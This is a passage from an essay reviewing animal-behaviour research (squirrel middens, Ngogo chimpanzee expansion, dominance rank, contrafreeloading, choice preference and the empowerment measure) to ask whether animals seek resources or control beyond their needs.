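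Armstrong suggests that the males were defending a place to meet and court females. The meadow lay beside the trees where females nested, and the males chose parts of it with tall perches. Of the 18 courtship encounters he saw, five took place in June and two on the territories with covered bushes, which is about what we would expect if nectar made no difference. This evidence is indirect, because Armstrong covered the bushes of only two males and did not measure how many young the males fathered.

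Courtship may also explain the unusually large hummingbird territories in Colorado in 1986, an observation that Stanford attributes to the biologist William Calder. But each male had few rivals to chase that year, so a larger territory would have been easier to defend, whatever he wanted it for.

### Squirrels that hold a midden for their young

Some red squirrels defend a second midden that benefits their young and not themselves. In October 1990, in central Alberta, Boutin, Larsen and Berteaux (*Anticipatory parental care*, 2000) removed male neighbours of 16 females, expecting females that had never bred to move to the vacant territories. None did, but by spring seven of the 13 surviving females had shifted their boundaries to take in a vacant midden as well as their own. Six of these seven had bred before, compared with about half of all the survivors. The seven females' territories were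 hardly any larger than in autumn, so they had presumably given up ground elsewhere.

The extra midden did not seem to help the mothers. Experienced females with two middens weighed no more in spring than those with one, conceived no earlier and had litters of about the same size. But in all six cases where a mother with two middens raised young to weaning, one of the young settled on the extra midden. Only one of the 15 mothers with a single midden had a young squirrel settle on her territory.

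A young squirrel is very unlikely to survive the winter without a midden, so the extra middens had a use. The females had taken them over up to four months before they showed any sign of mating. Boutin and colleagues call this "anticipatory" care, but the behavior doesn't require foresight, because having raised young before may make a female more inclined to claim a midden when one becomes free.

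The evidence that the mothers gained nothing is weaker, because it comes from comparing about six females with six others. A second midden might also save its owner in a worse winter.

Some red squirrel mothers give up their territory altogether, a behaviour Price and Boutin described in 1993. Berteaux and Boutin followed 485 litters over nine years in the Yukon for *Breeding Dispersal in Female North American Red Squirrels* (2000). Mothers kept the whole territory in 44% of cases, shared it with their young in 41%, and left it to them in 15%, typically moving about 80 metres. Young squirrels that received one of their mother's middens had a 75% chance of surviving the winter, compared with 58% for those that found a midden elsewhere.

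Berteaux and Boutin found no clear sign that leaving harmed the mothers. Of those that left, 58% survived the winter, compared with 70% of similar mothers that stayed. With 71 females in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. A later analysis, *Post-weaning parental care increases fitness but is not heritable* (2015), also found no drop in survival, and mothers that left had higher reproductive success that year than mothers that stayed.

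In the same analysis, a female that left once was no more likely than others to leave again. Mothers gave up their territories mainly when food had been scarce that year but a good autumn was coming. A squirrel that moves at such a time can expect to fill a new midden quickly. So whether these squirrels keep a territory depends on circumstances, even though they can't live without one.

### The chimpanzees of Ngogo

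Groups can also take land from other groups. Between 1998 and 2008, the chimpanzees of the Ngogo community in Kibale National Park, Uganda, killed 21 members of neighbouring communities. Thirteen of the victims lived to the northeast, and in 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees moved into that area, adding 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%, to their territory (Mitani, Watts and Amsler, 2010). Like the great tits whose neighbours were removed by biologists, the chimpanzees took more space once there was less resistance.

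Killing neighbours resembles Verner's spite in that those who do the work share the benefits with those who don't. Watts and Mitani note in *Boundary Patrols and Intergroup Encounters in Wild Chimpanzees* that patrolling a border takes time and energy and carries some risk, although males usually attack only when they greatly outnumber their victims. As Mitani told National Geographic (2010), others in the group share what the attackers win, so a male that stays at home can still eat the fruit from the new land. But the benefits stay within the group, whereas in Verner's case they go to every surviving rival. Since Ngogo males fathered all the young in the community, the males as a group gained whenever the females bred more successfully.

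#### What the extra land brought

*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared the females' breeding success in the three years before the expansion with their success in three years after it. The second period began eight months after the chimpanzees started using the new land, to allow for the length of a pregnancy.

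| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births in three years | 15 | 37 |
| Chance of an infant dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Young surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

The last row is projected from the birth and death rates in each period. When Wood and colleagues accounted for changes in the number and ages of the females, a female was still about 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year after the expansion as before it, though the uncertainty is large (plausible range 1.3 to 4.0).

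Fewer infants died at Ngogo, so the rise in births does not seem to come from mothers losing infants and conceiving again soon afterward, as chimpanzees often do. Wood and colleagues also checked whether more females happened to be without young infants, and found that this did not explain the increase. The fruit supply at Ngogo had grown over the long term, but the proportion of trees in fruit was no higher in the three years after the expansion than in the three years before.

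The researchers who studied the Ngogo chimpanzees conclude that the females were probably better fed because they had more land and less competition for food. The effect of better food is hard to separate from the effect of greater safety. Chimpanzees from other communities often kill infants, and the Ngogo chimpanzees had just killed many of the neighbours who posed that threat. More infants might therefore have survived even if the community had never used the new land. The study also compares one community before and after one event, and the earlier period may have been unusually bad for infants.

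Even so, the new land does not look like surplus, though it may have seemed generous before the community grew. In early 2010 its 154 members had about 0.23 square kilometres each, compared with the 0.19 they would have had on the old territory. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* gives later figures of about 200 chimpanzees on 35 square kilometres, from before the community divided. That is roughly 0.17 each, less than the 0.19 that members would have had in 2010 without the expansion.

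The males treat unfamiliar males as enemies, and that hostility could lead them to kill neighbours whether or not they had any use for the land. So none of this shows that they wanted more fruit or more infants.

#### The community divides

In June 2015, two clusters of Ngogo chimpanzees met near the centre of their territory. Normally they would have mingled, but one cluster ran away and the other chased it. By 2018 they had become separate communities, with 83 members in the west and 107 in the centre (UT Austin, *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, 2026), and the middle of the old territory had become a border.

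Sandel, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, report that after the Ngogo chimpanzees split into two groups, members of one group attacked the other 24 times over seven years, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The attackers, who belonged to the smaller western group, pushed their former companions out of much of the land the two groups had shared, according to Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026).

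Researchers don't know why the community divided. Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026) lists several possible causes that Sandel and colleagues discuss. The community may have grown too large for its males to stay on good terms, and food may have run short at some times of year. Several adult males died in 2014, and a new male became dominant in 2015. The 2009 expansion may also have contributed, because weaker neighbours gave the males less reason to stick together.

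### Is any of it useless?

None of these cases clearly shows an animal acquiring territory it has no use for. The swallows' spare boxes come closest, since no birds nest in them, but the pair seems to hold them only because they stand in space it would defend anyway. But biologists can nearly always think of some use for a territory after the fact, and courtship is that kind of explanation for the calliope hummingbirds' territories.

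A stricter test would be to put an empty box just outside the area a pair of swallows normally defends. If the pair began defending the box too, and gained no food, safety or young by doing so, Verner's hypothesis would be much harder to dismiss.

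## What does high rank bring, and do animals want it?

A baboon that loses a fight usually has to go on living beside the winner, whereas a tree swallow that loses a fight over a nest box can fly off and look for another. If the baboon keeps giving way when the two meet, the winner is dominant over it. An animal's dominance rank is its place in the order that these relationships form across the group.

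Stamps argues in *Dominance and Territoriality* (1999) that territories and dominance relationships begin with much the same kinds of fights. Which one results may depend on whether the two animals have room to move apart.

### How biologists measure rank

Biologists work out ranks by recording how encounters end. An animal wins if its opponent runs, hides or offers no resistance. If both animals end up doing the same thing, such as backing away, it's a draw.

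Counting wins can mislead, because beating a weak animal shows less than beating a strong one. Many researchers therefore use Elo ratings, a method borrowed from chess. If animals A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that A wins is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A wins, its rating rises by k(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that A wins, and B's rating falls by the same amount. The constant k determines how quickly ratings change. Suppose k is 100, A's rating is 1,200 and B's is 1,000. A should then win 76% of the time. A win for A moves 24 points from B to A, while a win for B moves 76 points from A to B.

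Rank is purely relative, unlike a winter store, so one animal can rise only if another falls. The alpha, the animal that outranks all others in its group, can't rise any further, so nobody can test whether it has had enough by offering it more rank. Observers have to look instead at what animals give up to keep a high rank, and at whether lower-ranked animals try to take it.

### What high rank brings

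An animal that others yield to can use its position to get food, mates, a safe place to rest or better treatment from its group. This makes rank a general-purpose resource, but the benefits differ between species and between the sexes.

*Fitness-Related Benefits of Dominance in Primates* (Majolo et al., 2012) combined 94 studies of 25 primate species. Dominant males mated more often and had more young than subordinate males. Infants of dominant females were more likely to survive their first year, but dominant females did not feed significantly better than subordinates. They also had no more young once the analysis accounted for similarities between related species.

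A larger analysis, *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals* (Shivani, Huchard and Lukas, 2022), collected 444 estimates from 86 species of how strongly a female's rank is associated with her breeding success. The average was equivalent to a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.3, so rank accounts for roughly 5% to 8% of the differences in breeding success between females. In a group of two, for example, the dominant female might have zero to six young and the subordinate zero to four.

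The true average may be lower. Statistically significant results were about four times as likely to appear in the literature as results that were far from significant. Small studies also tended to report larger benefits, though the benefit persisted in the larger studies.

Shivani and colleagues found that social setting affected the benefits of rank more than food scarcity did. Rank brought the largest benefits in species where a single dominant female breeds and the others help to raise her young. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, rank did not matter more where food was scarce.

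Access to food may still explain some of the benefit of high rank. According to *Insights into the evolution of social systems and species from baboon studies*, high-ranking female baboons resume their reproductive cycles sooner after giving birth. So do females that feed on crops or discarded human food. Both groups may resume cycling sooner because they recover their energy faster.

Kaburu and colleagues compared 27 kinds of primates and found that the steepness of a hierarchy, roughly how reliably higher-ranking animals beat lower-ranking ones, did not predict how much the higher-ranking animals gained from their rank. This suggests that winning fights and gaining benefits are partly separate.

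#### Hyenas that inherit their rank

A strong, healthy female might have both a high rank and many young without one causing the other. This explanation is less likely for spotted hyenas, because a female's rank depends little on her strength. *Demographic turnover can be a leading driver of hierarchy dynamics* reports that a young hyena normally ranks below her mother and above her older sisters. Scientific American reports that researchers have seen small hyenas dominate larger ones, and badly wounded hyenas dominate healthy ones.

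Under these rules, a hyena can lose rank without losing a fight. When the alpha has a daughter, the daughter eventually ranks second, and every female below her moves down one place.

Strauss and Holekamp (2019), in *Social alliances improve rank and fitness in convention-based societies*, studied 27 years of records covering five generations of hyenas in Kenya. Females that repeatedly joined forces with their closest allies were likely to rise in rank. A change in rank could greatly affect how many young a female had in her lifetime, and the effect could grow over generations because daughters start from their mother's position.

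Even when animals inherit their rank, something other than rank may explain why high-ranking animals do better. *Juvenile rank acquisition is associated with fitness independent of adult rank* (Strauss, Shizuka and Holekamp, 2020) found that young hyenas that fell short of the rank they should have inherited did worse later, whatever rank they held as adults. The low rank may have harmed them, or they may have been weak or poorly cared for from the start.

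### The strain of being first

In many primates, high rank goes with better health, but alpha male baboons seem to be an exception. In *Life at the Top*, Gesquiere, Learn and colleagues (2011) measured glucocorticoids, often called stress hormones, in the droppings of 125 wild males in Amboseli, Kenya, over nine years. These hormones release energy when an animal faces a challenge. High levels are useful for a short time but can weaken the immune system if they last.

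Among males ranked second or below, those with lower ranks had higher levels of these hormones. Alphas, however, had higher levels than males ranked second to eighth, and about the same levels as males ranked ninth to fourteenth. When the same male ranked first in some months and second in others, his levels were higher while he was alpha, so the difference was not just due to tense males tending to reach the top.

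Alphas and second-ranking males were challenged about equally often by males ranked below them, and females groomed them about equally often. But alphas were in aggressive encounters 17% more often and spent 29% more time guarding fertile females from other males. Gesquiere and colleagues suspected that both activities used up the alphas' energy.

A later study, *Energetic costs of social dominance in wild male baboons* (Gesquiere, Adjangba and colleagues, 2025), supports only half of that explanation. It covered 204 males over 14 years and added measurements of a thyroid hormone that falls when an animal uses more energy than it takes in. Alphas had 6% higher stress hormone levels than other males and lower thyroid hormone levels. According to Duke Today's *Being a Ladies’ Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons* (2025), males that spent more time guarding females showed these changes,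 but males that fought or threatened others more often did not. A guarding male often has to abandon food he has started to dig up because the female has walked away.

The alpha's problem therefore seems to come from how he uses his rank, and other alphas may use theirs less. In *Mate-guarding constrains feeding activity but not energetic status* (Girard-Buttoz, Heistermann and colleagues, 2014), long-tailed macaques that guarded females fed less but did not run short of energy. The alphas also guarded females less than their rank should have allowed, perhaps because they had enough or because they could not keep up with more than one female at a time.

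Alpha male baboons keep their position for a fairly short time, and they monopolise females less than their rank alone would predict. Second-ranking males do slightly better than expected. According to Duke Today, top-ranking males also age faster and die younger. Ranking first may therefore be only a little better for a male baboon than ranking second, and he might do as well by staying second for longer.

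### What happened when experimenters assigned the ranks

The baboons had to win their rank, so its effects are hard to separate from the effects of what they did to get and keep it. Snyder-Mackler, Sanz and colleagues (2016), in *Social status alters immune regulation and response to infection in macaques*, largely avoided this problem by controlling which animals ranked high. They formed nine groups of five captive female rhesus macaques, introducing the females one at a time, and those introduced earlier usually ranked higher. After a year, the researchers put females of similar rank together in new groups, again one at a time, so many of them had to change rank, and a female's second rank was almost unrelated to her first.

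Low-ranking females suffered more harassment and took part in less grooming. Rank also affected the activity of many genes in their immune cells, especially in natural killer cells, which attack infected cells. In natural killer cells, the activity of 1,676 genes varied with rank, and genes linked to inflammation were more active in low-ranking females. When the researchers exposed blood samples to a substance from bacteria, the samples from low-ranking females reacted more strongly.

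These effects mostly followed a female's current rank. About 80% of the rank-sensitive genes in natural killer cells responded to rank in the same direction in both years, even though the females had changed ranks, so rank seems to have caused the differences. This doesn't show that low-ranking females were sicker, because the differences are in cells and a strong inflammatory response can help against some infections.

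High rank did not put these females under the strain that alpha baboons face, perhaps because they had no mates to guard. Baboons and macaques may be more alike at low rank. Gesquiere and colleagues suggested in 2011 that low-ranking male baboons were short of food, but later thyroid measurements showed no energy shortage and pointed to social stress instead.

In natural killer cells, grooming statistically accounted for part of the link between rank and gene activity in a third of the rank-sensitive genes, while harassment did so in only 8%. A macaque could therefore get much of the benefit of high rank by having more grooming partners, even if it had no interest in rank.

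### Do animals want rank or what they are fighting over?

A monkey that drives another away from a fig tree gains figs and perhaps some Elo points. The figs may be all it wanted.

Bernstein (1981), in *Dominance*, made a similar objection to how biologists talked about dominance. Dominance is a relationship between particular animals, rather than a trait of one animal, as long teeth are. An animal can genetically inherit traits that help it dominate others, but not dominance itself. Bernstein warned that rankings might reflect "our own ability to count" more than anything important in the animals' society.

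A group of six monkeys contains 15 pairs. If each monkey remembers which of the other five to avoid, a biologist may be able to rank them from first to sixth, but no monkey needs to know its own rank or want a higher one.

Ordinary learning could produce these relationships. Stamps compares a bite to the electric shocks psychologists use in learning experiments. If Y bites X during a fight, X is less likely to challenge Y again and more likely to signal submission when they next meet. Both animals then avoid further injury. A stable hierarchy could therefore arise because animals want food and want to avoid being bitten.

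Some aggression does not seem to be about rank. Davidian (2022), in *Why do the top dogs get the prettiest ladies?*, describes low-ranking male hyenas that rush at a jackal, a rock or the research vehicle when no weaker hyena is nearby, although charging at a rock does not raise a hyena's rank.

The best evidence that an animal wants rank for its own sake would be that it gives up something else it wants in exchange for rank that brings no other benefit. Nobody seems to have done that experiment. The closest one measures how much monkeys will give up to look at one another.

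#### Juice for a look at a face

In *Monkeys Pay Per View*, Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005) let thirsty male rhesus macaques choose between two squares on a screen by looking at one. One square brought fruit juice, and the other brought juice and a picture shown for less than a second. By varying the amounts of juice, the experimenters found the amounts at which a monkey chose both squares equally often. The difference between those amounts was how much juice the picture was worth to the monkey.

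The monkeys accepted less juice to see the faces of high-status monkeys, but needed extra juice to choose the faces of low-status ones. The difference was about 10% of the average amount of juice. All four monkeys showed this pattern, although two had high status and two had low. They also gave up juice to see females' hindquarters.

Deaner and colleagues take this as evidence that the monkeys wanted useful information. A powerful male can attack a monkey or take its food, so it helps to know what he is doing, whether or not the monkey wants his rank. The monkeys did not look longer at high-status faces once the faces appeared, possibly because a long stare is a threat among macaques.

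The preference also varies between individuals. In *Serotonin Transporter Genotype Modulates Social Reward and Punishment in Rhesus Macaques*, Platt and colleagues (2009) compared monkeys with two versions of a gene that affects the brain chemical serotonin. Monkeys with one version gave up juice to see high-status males, while those with the other looked only if they received extra juice. So macaques notice rank and care about it, but some would rather avoid seeing a superior.

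### How winning leads to more winning

In many species, an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to win its next one, even against a different opponent. Biologists call this the winner effect. A loss can have the opposite effect. Repeated wins alone don't prove the winner effect, because a strong animal would also keep winning. Researchers have to arrange the result of the first fight, or change whatever that result alters in the brain.

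A small winner effect can separate animals that began as equals. Suppose two animals each have a 50% chance of winning their first fight, and each win multiplies the winner's odds in the next fight by 1.5. The winner of the first fight has a 60% chance of winning the second. If it keeps winning, its chance rises to 69% in the third and 77% in the fourth. One of the two wins all of the first three fights 42% of the time, compared with 25% if earlier results made no difference. An observer might conclude that the winner was stronger or more ambitious when it was only lucky at the start.

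Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, found a brain circuit behind the effect in mice. They used the tube test, in which two mice meet head-on in a narrow tube and one forces the other to back out. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired when a mouse made an effort during the contest. Mice began to win as soon as the experimenters activated this region, and they lost when the experimenters inhibited it.

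These neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain. Strengthening or weakening this connection produced lasting changes in a mouse's rank, so the connection seems to store the mouse's history of wins and losses. Zhou and colleagues also found that the same circuit carries dominance over from one kind of contest to another.

The transfer suggests that mice learn something more general than how to push in a tube. But they may just be learning to keep trying once a contest has begun, which is different from wanting high rank. A mouse that wanted only food, warmth and space could still persist in every contest over them.

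Even so, the winner effect is very different from satiation, because winning makes an animal more likely to win its next contest, whereas eating makes it less hungry. The effect doesn't show whether winners also seek out more contests. Experimenters could test this by letting a mouse choose whether to enter the tube when there is no food or shelter at the other end.

### Does dominance follow testosterone?

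The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun claim in an essay that the drive to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Testosterone does affect both muscle and aggression. In *The costs of dominance* (2010), Muehlenbein and Watts add that high levels also make an animal use more energy and can weaken its immune system, so more testosterone isn't always better.

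The baboon data partly support the claim. Among the Amboseli males, testosterone rose steadily with rank, except that alphas had no more than second-ranking males, even though they fought more and spent more time guarding females. Gesquiere and colleagues suggest that the alphas' stress hormones may have suppressed their testosterone.

Competition may also raise testosterone. According to the challenge hypothesis, testosterone rises when an animal is about to need it, for example when it faces rivals. Researchers therefore expected high-ranking males to have more testosterone mainly when the hierarchy was unstable. In Amboseli, the link between testosterone and rank was about the same in stable and unstable months. This counts against the prediction, but it doesn't show that testosterone made the males seek rank.

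Elephants fit the claim better. Male elephants periodically enter musth, a state in which their testosterone rises sharply and they become much more aggressive. A male in musth can often make a larger male back down, although his intelligence has not changed.

The claim looks too simple once females are considered. Female macaques form clear hierarchies, and in the experiment with 45 females, order of arrival largely determined their rank. Female hyenas outrank males, and their rank among themselves depends mainly on birth. Hyenas are a complicated example because females are exposed to unusually high levels of male hormones before birth, but those hormones don't explain why a younger sister outranks an older one.

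Intelligence alone doesn't produce a hierarchy. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone, so they have no large groups to dominate, although one may still give way to another when they meet. The contrast with baboons has at least as much to do with group living as with hormones.

Most of these findings concern the rank animals hold, but an animal can hold a high rank without having sought it. A fair test of the claim would compare species that differ in intelligence and hormones by how hard their members try to rise in rank when they have the chance.

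### Animals that wait their turn

Many animals that would gain a lot from a higher rank don't try to take it. Davidian reports that male spotted hyenas queue for rank and that most of them eventually move up. In species where one female does all the breeding, the other females rarely fight among themselves until her position becomes vacant.

An animal that badly wants the top rank may do better to wait for it than to fight. Suppose a male who reaches the top fathers ten young on average, and a male in the queue has a 60% chance of living long enough to get there. If he waits, he can expect six young. If he challenges the alpha now, he has a 50% chance of winning and will die if he loses, so he can expect five. He should wait, but if the alpha falls ill and the challenger's chance of winning rises to 70%, he should attack.

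The females that start to compete when a breeding position opens up therefore look like cases of bounded capability. They wanted the position all along, or at least wanted it again as soon as they could have it. Shivani and colleagues describe another possibility: a settled order benefits every member of a group, even those at the bottom, because it prevents constant fighting. An animal might then do best to find the position that suits its abilities rather than climb as high as it can.

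Female hyenas mostly keep the rank order they inherit. PBS's *For Hyenas, Climbing the Social Ladder is Easier with Friends* reports that Strauss and Holekamp's records included more than 12,500 aggressive interactions among 249 adult females. Only a small fraction were successful challenges by a lower-ranking female, and far more often a high-ranking female was asserting the rank she already had. Male crested macaques behave somewhat similarly. *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates* reports that most of their alliances were between two males that both outranked their target.

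A hyena that researchers named Waffles started as the lowest-ranking female in her clan and was neither large nor especially strong. Over one year, with the help of allies, she displaced one higher-ranking female after another until she was the alpha. In a typical challenge, two females walk shoulder to shoulder towards a superior with their tails bristling. The superior either stands her ground or lies low with her tail between her legs.

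Waffles is the best candidate here for an animal that wanted rank itself, because she kept climbing long after she had left the bottom of the hierarchy. But each step up also gave her better access to food, and each win may have made the next one easier. She also had less to lose than a mid-ranking female, who might end up lower if a challenge failed. To show that a mid-ranking female was content with her place, researchers would need to find one who had strong allies but didn't challenge a weak superior who had none.

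## Will animals work for food or choices they do not need?

Each time Waffles the hyena rose in rank, she also gained better access to food, so we can't tell whether she wanted power for its own sake. Experimenters can separate these motives in captive animals by giving an animal more food than it can eat, then letting it work for more of the same food or choose between equally good ways of getting it. An animal that cares only about eating has no reason to do either, but one that wants control over its surroundings might do both.

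### Pressing a lever beside a full dish

Psychologists call it contrafreeloading when an animal works for food while identical food is freely available. In the classic experiment, Jensen (1963) taught 200 rats to press a lever for one food pellet per press. The rats made between 40 and 1,280 rewarded presses, depending on their group. Jensen then put a dish of 250 pellets in the box. Mishima (2016) reports in *A review of researches on animal's "work"* that 44% of the rats got at least half of their food by pressing.

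Most of the rats therefore ate mainly from the dish, but they still pressed for some of their food, although theories of learning and foraging predicted that they would hardly press at all. In *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, Neuringer (1969) reported that pigeons also pecked a disk for grain when identical grain was beside them, and concluded that producing food can be its own reward.

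Jensen's rats had not seen the dish of free food before the test, so some may have avoided it out of caution. That can't be the whole explanation, because animals with equal experience of free and earned food also choose to work for some of their food. But the results vary a lot. In one later experiment, only three of 25 hungry rats preferred pressing a lever for food, and the others relied more on the free food as the days passed.

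A full dish also lets a rat eat faster than a lever does. Singh (1970) removed this difference by delivering the free pellets at the same rate as the earned ones, and the rats still preferred to press. Morgan (1974) used similar equipment and found the opposite. Singh also tested children aged five and six, who could get marbles by pressing a lever or by sitting on a chair. They got 63% of their marbles from the lever. The marbles were a little like money, since the children could swap them for toys.

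A rat that presses a lever for half its pellets may end the day with no more food than one that eats them all from a dish. Contrafreeloading therefore differs from a squirrel's hoarding of cones it never uses, which creates a surplus. It bears on instrumental convergence only if the extra work brings something more general than food, such as information or control.

### Hunger and effort

In 1997 Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus reviewed the experiments and concluded that animals contrafreeload (work for food when the same food is freely available) less when they are hungry and when the work is harder. For example, Carder and Berkowitz (1970) found that rats preferred earned pellets to free ones when earning a pellet took one or two presses, but preferred free pellets when it took ten.

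Budgerigars also sometimes choose food they have to work for when free food is available. In *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 birds pairs of containers in which the food was open, under wood shavings, or under both shavings and plastic wrap. The birds went first to the shavings about as often as to the open food (32 times against 30), but they chose the wrapped container less often than the open food (24 against 41). After eight hours without food, they spent a smaller share of their time at the wrapped container.

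When they had not gone without food, six of the 12 budgerigars spent most of their time at the harder container of each pair. This count overstates how much they contrafreeloaded, because one of the three pairings offered two tasks and no free food. Still, the birds tolerated frequent failure. They didn't reach the food in 56 of the 99 trials in which they spent time at the wrapped container.

### Parrots, dogs and cats

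Almost every species tested, except domestic cats, contrafreeloads to some extent, according to Lafeber's *Inside Dr. Pepperberg's Lab*. *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* describes tests in which eight kea, a playful parrot from New Zealand, chose between open and enclosed food. The kea would open a container to get food they liked better, chose at chance when the two foods were identical, and would not work for food they liked less. Grey parrots behaved much the same, though the kea did more work overall. When the choice was between shelled and unshelled walnuts, two of five Greys preferred shelling them, but no kea did.

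An animal that chooses at chance between work and no work shows no preference for either saving effort or working. The container may have been too easy to open for the birds to care. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* reports that pet dogs were also willing to work for food but did not prefer to.

The evidence on cats used to come from six laboratory animals kept below their normal weight, which might have been too hungry to work for food when free food was available. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, therefore tested normally fed pets at home. Owners put equal amounts of food in a tray and in a puzzle of the same size, and the cats had to scoop the food out of the puzzle with their paws. Seventeen cats completed about ten trials of 30 minutes each.

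None of the cats ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle. Delgado and colleagues classed four cats as willing to contrafreeload, but these four ate most of the food in both places. Each ate from the tray first in at least 60% of trials, and one did so every time. They may have finished the free food and then worked for the rest because they were still hungry.

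### Working for information

A wild animal that knows only one source of food risks going hungry when that source runs out. Inglis and others have argued that animals contrafreeload to stay informed about alternatives. This would explain why hunger reduces contrafreeloading, since a starving animal needs food more urgently than it needs information.

Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999), in *Contrafreeloading in starlings*, tested this idea with eight wild-caught birds. Each bird had a dish of plain food and a dish of food mixed with sand, under a plastic cover that the bird had to pierce. The starlings ate more of the plain food when the cover was transparent and more of the food in the sand when it was opaque. The work was the same in both cases, so the digging itself can't have been what attracted them.

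In a second experiment, 12 starlings spent three days with four dishes that contained different amounts of food. Bean and colleagues then took away the richest dish and filled the other three with only sand. Nine of the birds went first to the dish that had been second best, so they had learned useful information about the other dishes.

But eight hours without food made the starlings contrafreeload less, with no detectable effect on what they learned. The experiment used so few birds that it could have missed a moderate effect, but a few pecks may be enough to find out what a dish contains. If so, gathering information doesn't easily explain why the starlings in the first experiment kept digging for four days.

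Varying uncertainty is a less decisive test of the information explanation than it seems. Forkman gave gerbils one dish of sand with 30 seeds and another with 250, and they took most of their food from the poorer dish, possibly because they were less sure what it held. But he also found that gerbils contrafreeloaded less when the contents of the dishes changed a lot from session to session. Bean and colleagues point out that the information explanation can account for this result, because knowledge that soon goes out of date isn't very useful, but that it could also have accounted for the opposite result.

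Wild rats gave clearer evidence. Inglis and Shepherd (1994) trained them on two levers that delivered the same food, then added an unpleasant drug to the food from one lever. In later sessions the rats still made 30% to 40% of their presses on that lever, though they ate little of its food. They were probably checking whether the food had become safe again.

### Habits, lights and bare cages

Some contrafreeloading may have more to do with the equipment than with food. A feeder usually clicks and lights up when an animal earns a meal, while a dish of free food does not. Alferink and colleagues (1973) trained pigeons to peck up to 300 times for grain and a brief light. They then made grain freely available, so that pecking produced only the light. The birds kept pecking, though less than before, and pecked much less once the light stopped too. The light had presumably become attractive because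 it used to come with food, and the token may have become attractive for the same reason to the ravens that traded bottle caps.

Wallace and colleagues (1973) let pigeons eat from a full dish or peck for grain, and varied which source came with a click and a change of lighting. When pecking produced these effects, the pigeons pecked despite the full dish. When pecking brought only grain, and putting their heads in the dish set off the click and darkened the box, they almost stopped pecking. In another test, neither source of food required pecking, and the pigeons preferred the dish that responded to their visits.

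A caged pigeon may work for a click because it has little else to do. If boredom matters, animals from dull surroundings should contrafreeload more. Coburn and Tarte (1976), in *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, raised eight rats in either barren or enriched cages for 39 days, then gave them a lever and free pellets. The rats from barren cages quickly learned to press the lever and continued to prefer it, while the others didn't learn to use it. But in a 1973 experiment by Tarte and others, rats from both the most barren and the most interesting cages ate mainly free food.

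Grey parrots that damage their own feathers also complicate the boredom explanation. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* reports that they work for food less than healthy parrots do. If the damage is a sign of boredom, we would expect them to work more.

These results also fit the psychologist Robert White's 1959 theory that animals need to affect their surroundings and find it rewarding when they succeed. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* applies this theory to contrafreeloading and notes that it is compatible with the information explanation. To distinguish control from stimulation, an experimenter could give two pigeons the same clicks and lights but let only one pigeon cause them. If the other pigeon stayed just as interested in the place where they occurred, control would not explain the interest.

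### Choosing to choose

In contrafreeloading, control over food comes with work, but a choice between identical options needn't involve any extra work. Catania and Sagvolden (1980) gave pigeons two keys that each led to a different set of four keys. One set had three green keys and one red, and the other had one green and three red. Pecking a green key brought food after the same delay in both sets, and pecking a red key brought nothing. The first two keys led to their sets equally often, so neither offered food at a higher rate. The pigeons showed a small but consistent preference for the set with three green keys.

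Suzuki (1999) reported a preference for free choice in long-tailed macaques as well. Perdue and colleagues (2014) tested capuchins and rhesus macaques with a set of computer tasks. A monkey could touch one symbol to choose the order of the tasks itself, or another to have the computer choose. The monkeys did the same tasks either way and got about the same amount of food.

With enough experience, all the monkeys preferred choosing the order themselves to getting a random one. When Perdue and colleagues had the computer repeat an order that the monkey had chosen earlier, only some of the monkeys still preferred to choose, and their preference was weaker. So part of the appeal of choosing was getting the order they liked, and for some monkeys that may have been all of it.

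Catania suggested that natural selection might favour a preference for alternatives because food sources can disappear or be lost to competitors. For example, if each source failed on one day in ten, independently of the others, a bird with one source would eat on 90% of days, a bird with two on 99% and a bird with three on 99.9%. A pigeon with this preference would show it even in a laboratory where the keys never fail.

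### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a way to measure how much control an agent has, which they called empowerment. It is the capacity of an agent's actions to determine its future states:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here s is the agent's present state, A is its action and S′ is the state that follows. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which is how much someone could learn about the action by seeing the resulting state. The maximum is over all the probabilities p(a) the agent could assign to its actions. An action can be a single step or a long sequence of steps.

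If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An animal that can stay put or go through one door can reach two states, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. With three doors to different places, it can reach four states and has 2 bits. If all three doors lead to the same place, it is back to 1 bit. Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. If an animal has two actions, and each produces the intended result 90% of the time and the other result 10% of the time, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

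Empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so it comes close to measuring general-purpose power. But it does depend on which states we count as different. If we distinguish only between food and no food, a pigeon has 1 bit of empowerment whether it has three green keys or one. If we also count which key the bird pecks, empowerment is still equal because both sets have four keys. Empowerment therefore can't explain why the pigeons preferred three green keys, and they seem to have wanted more ways of getting food rather than more possible futures.

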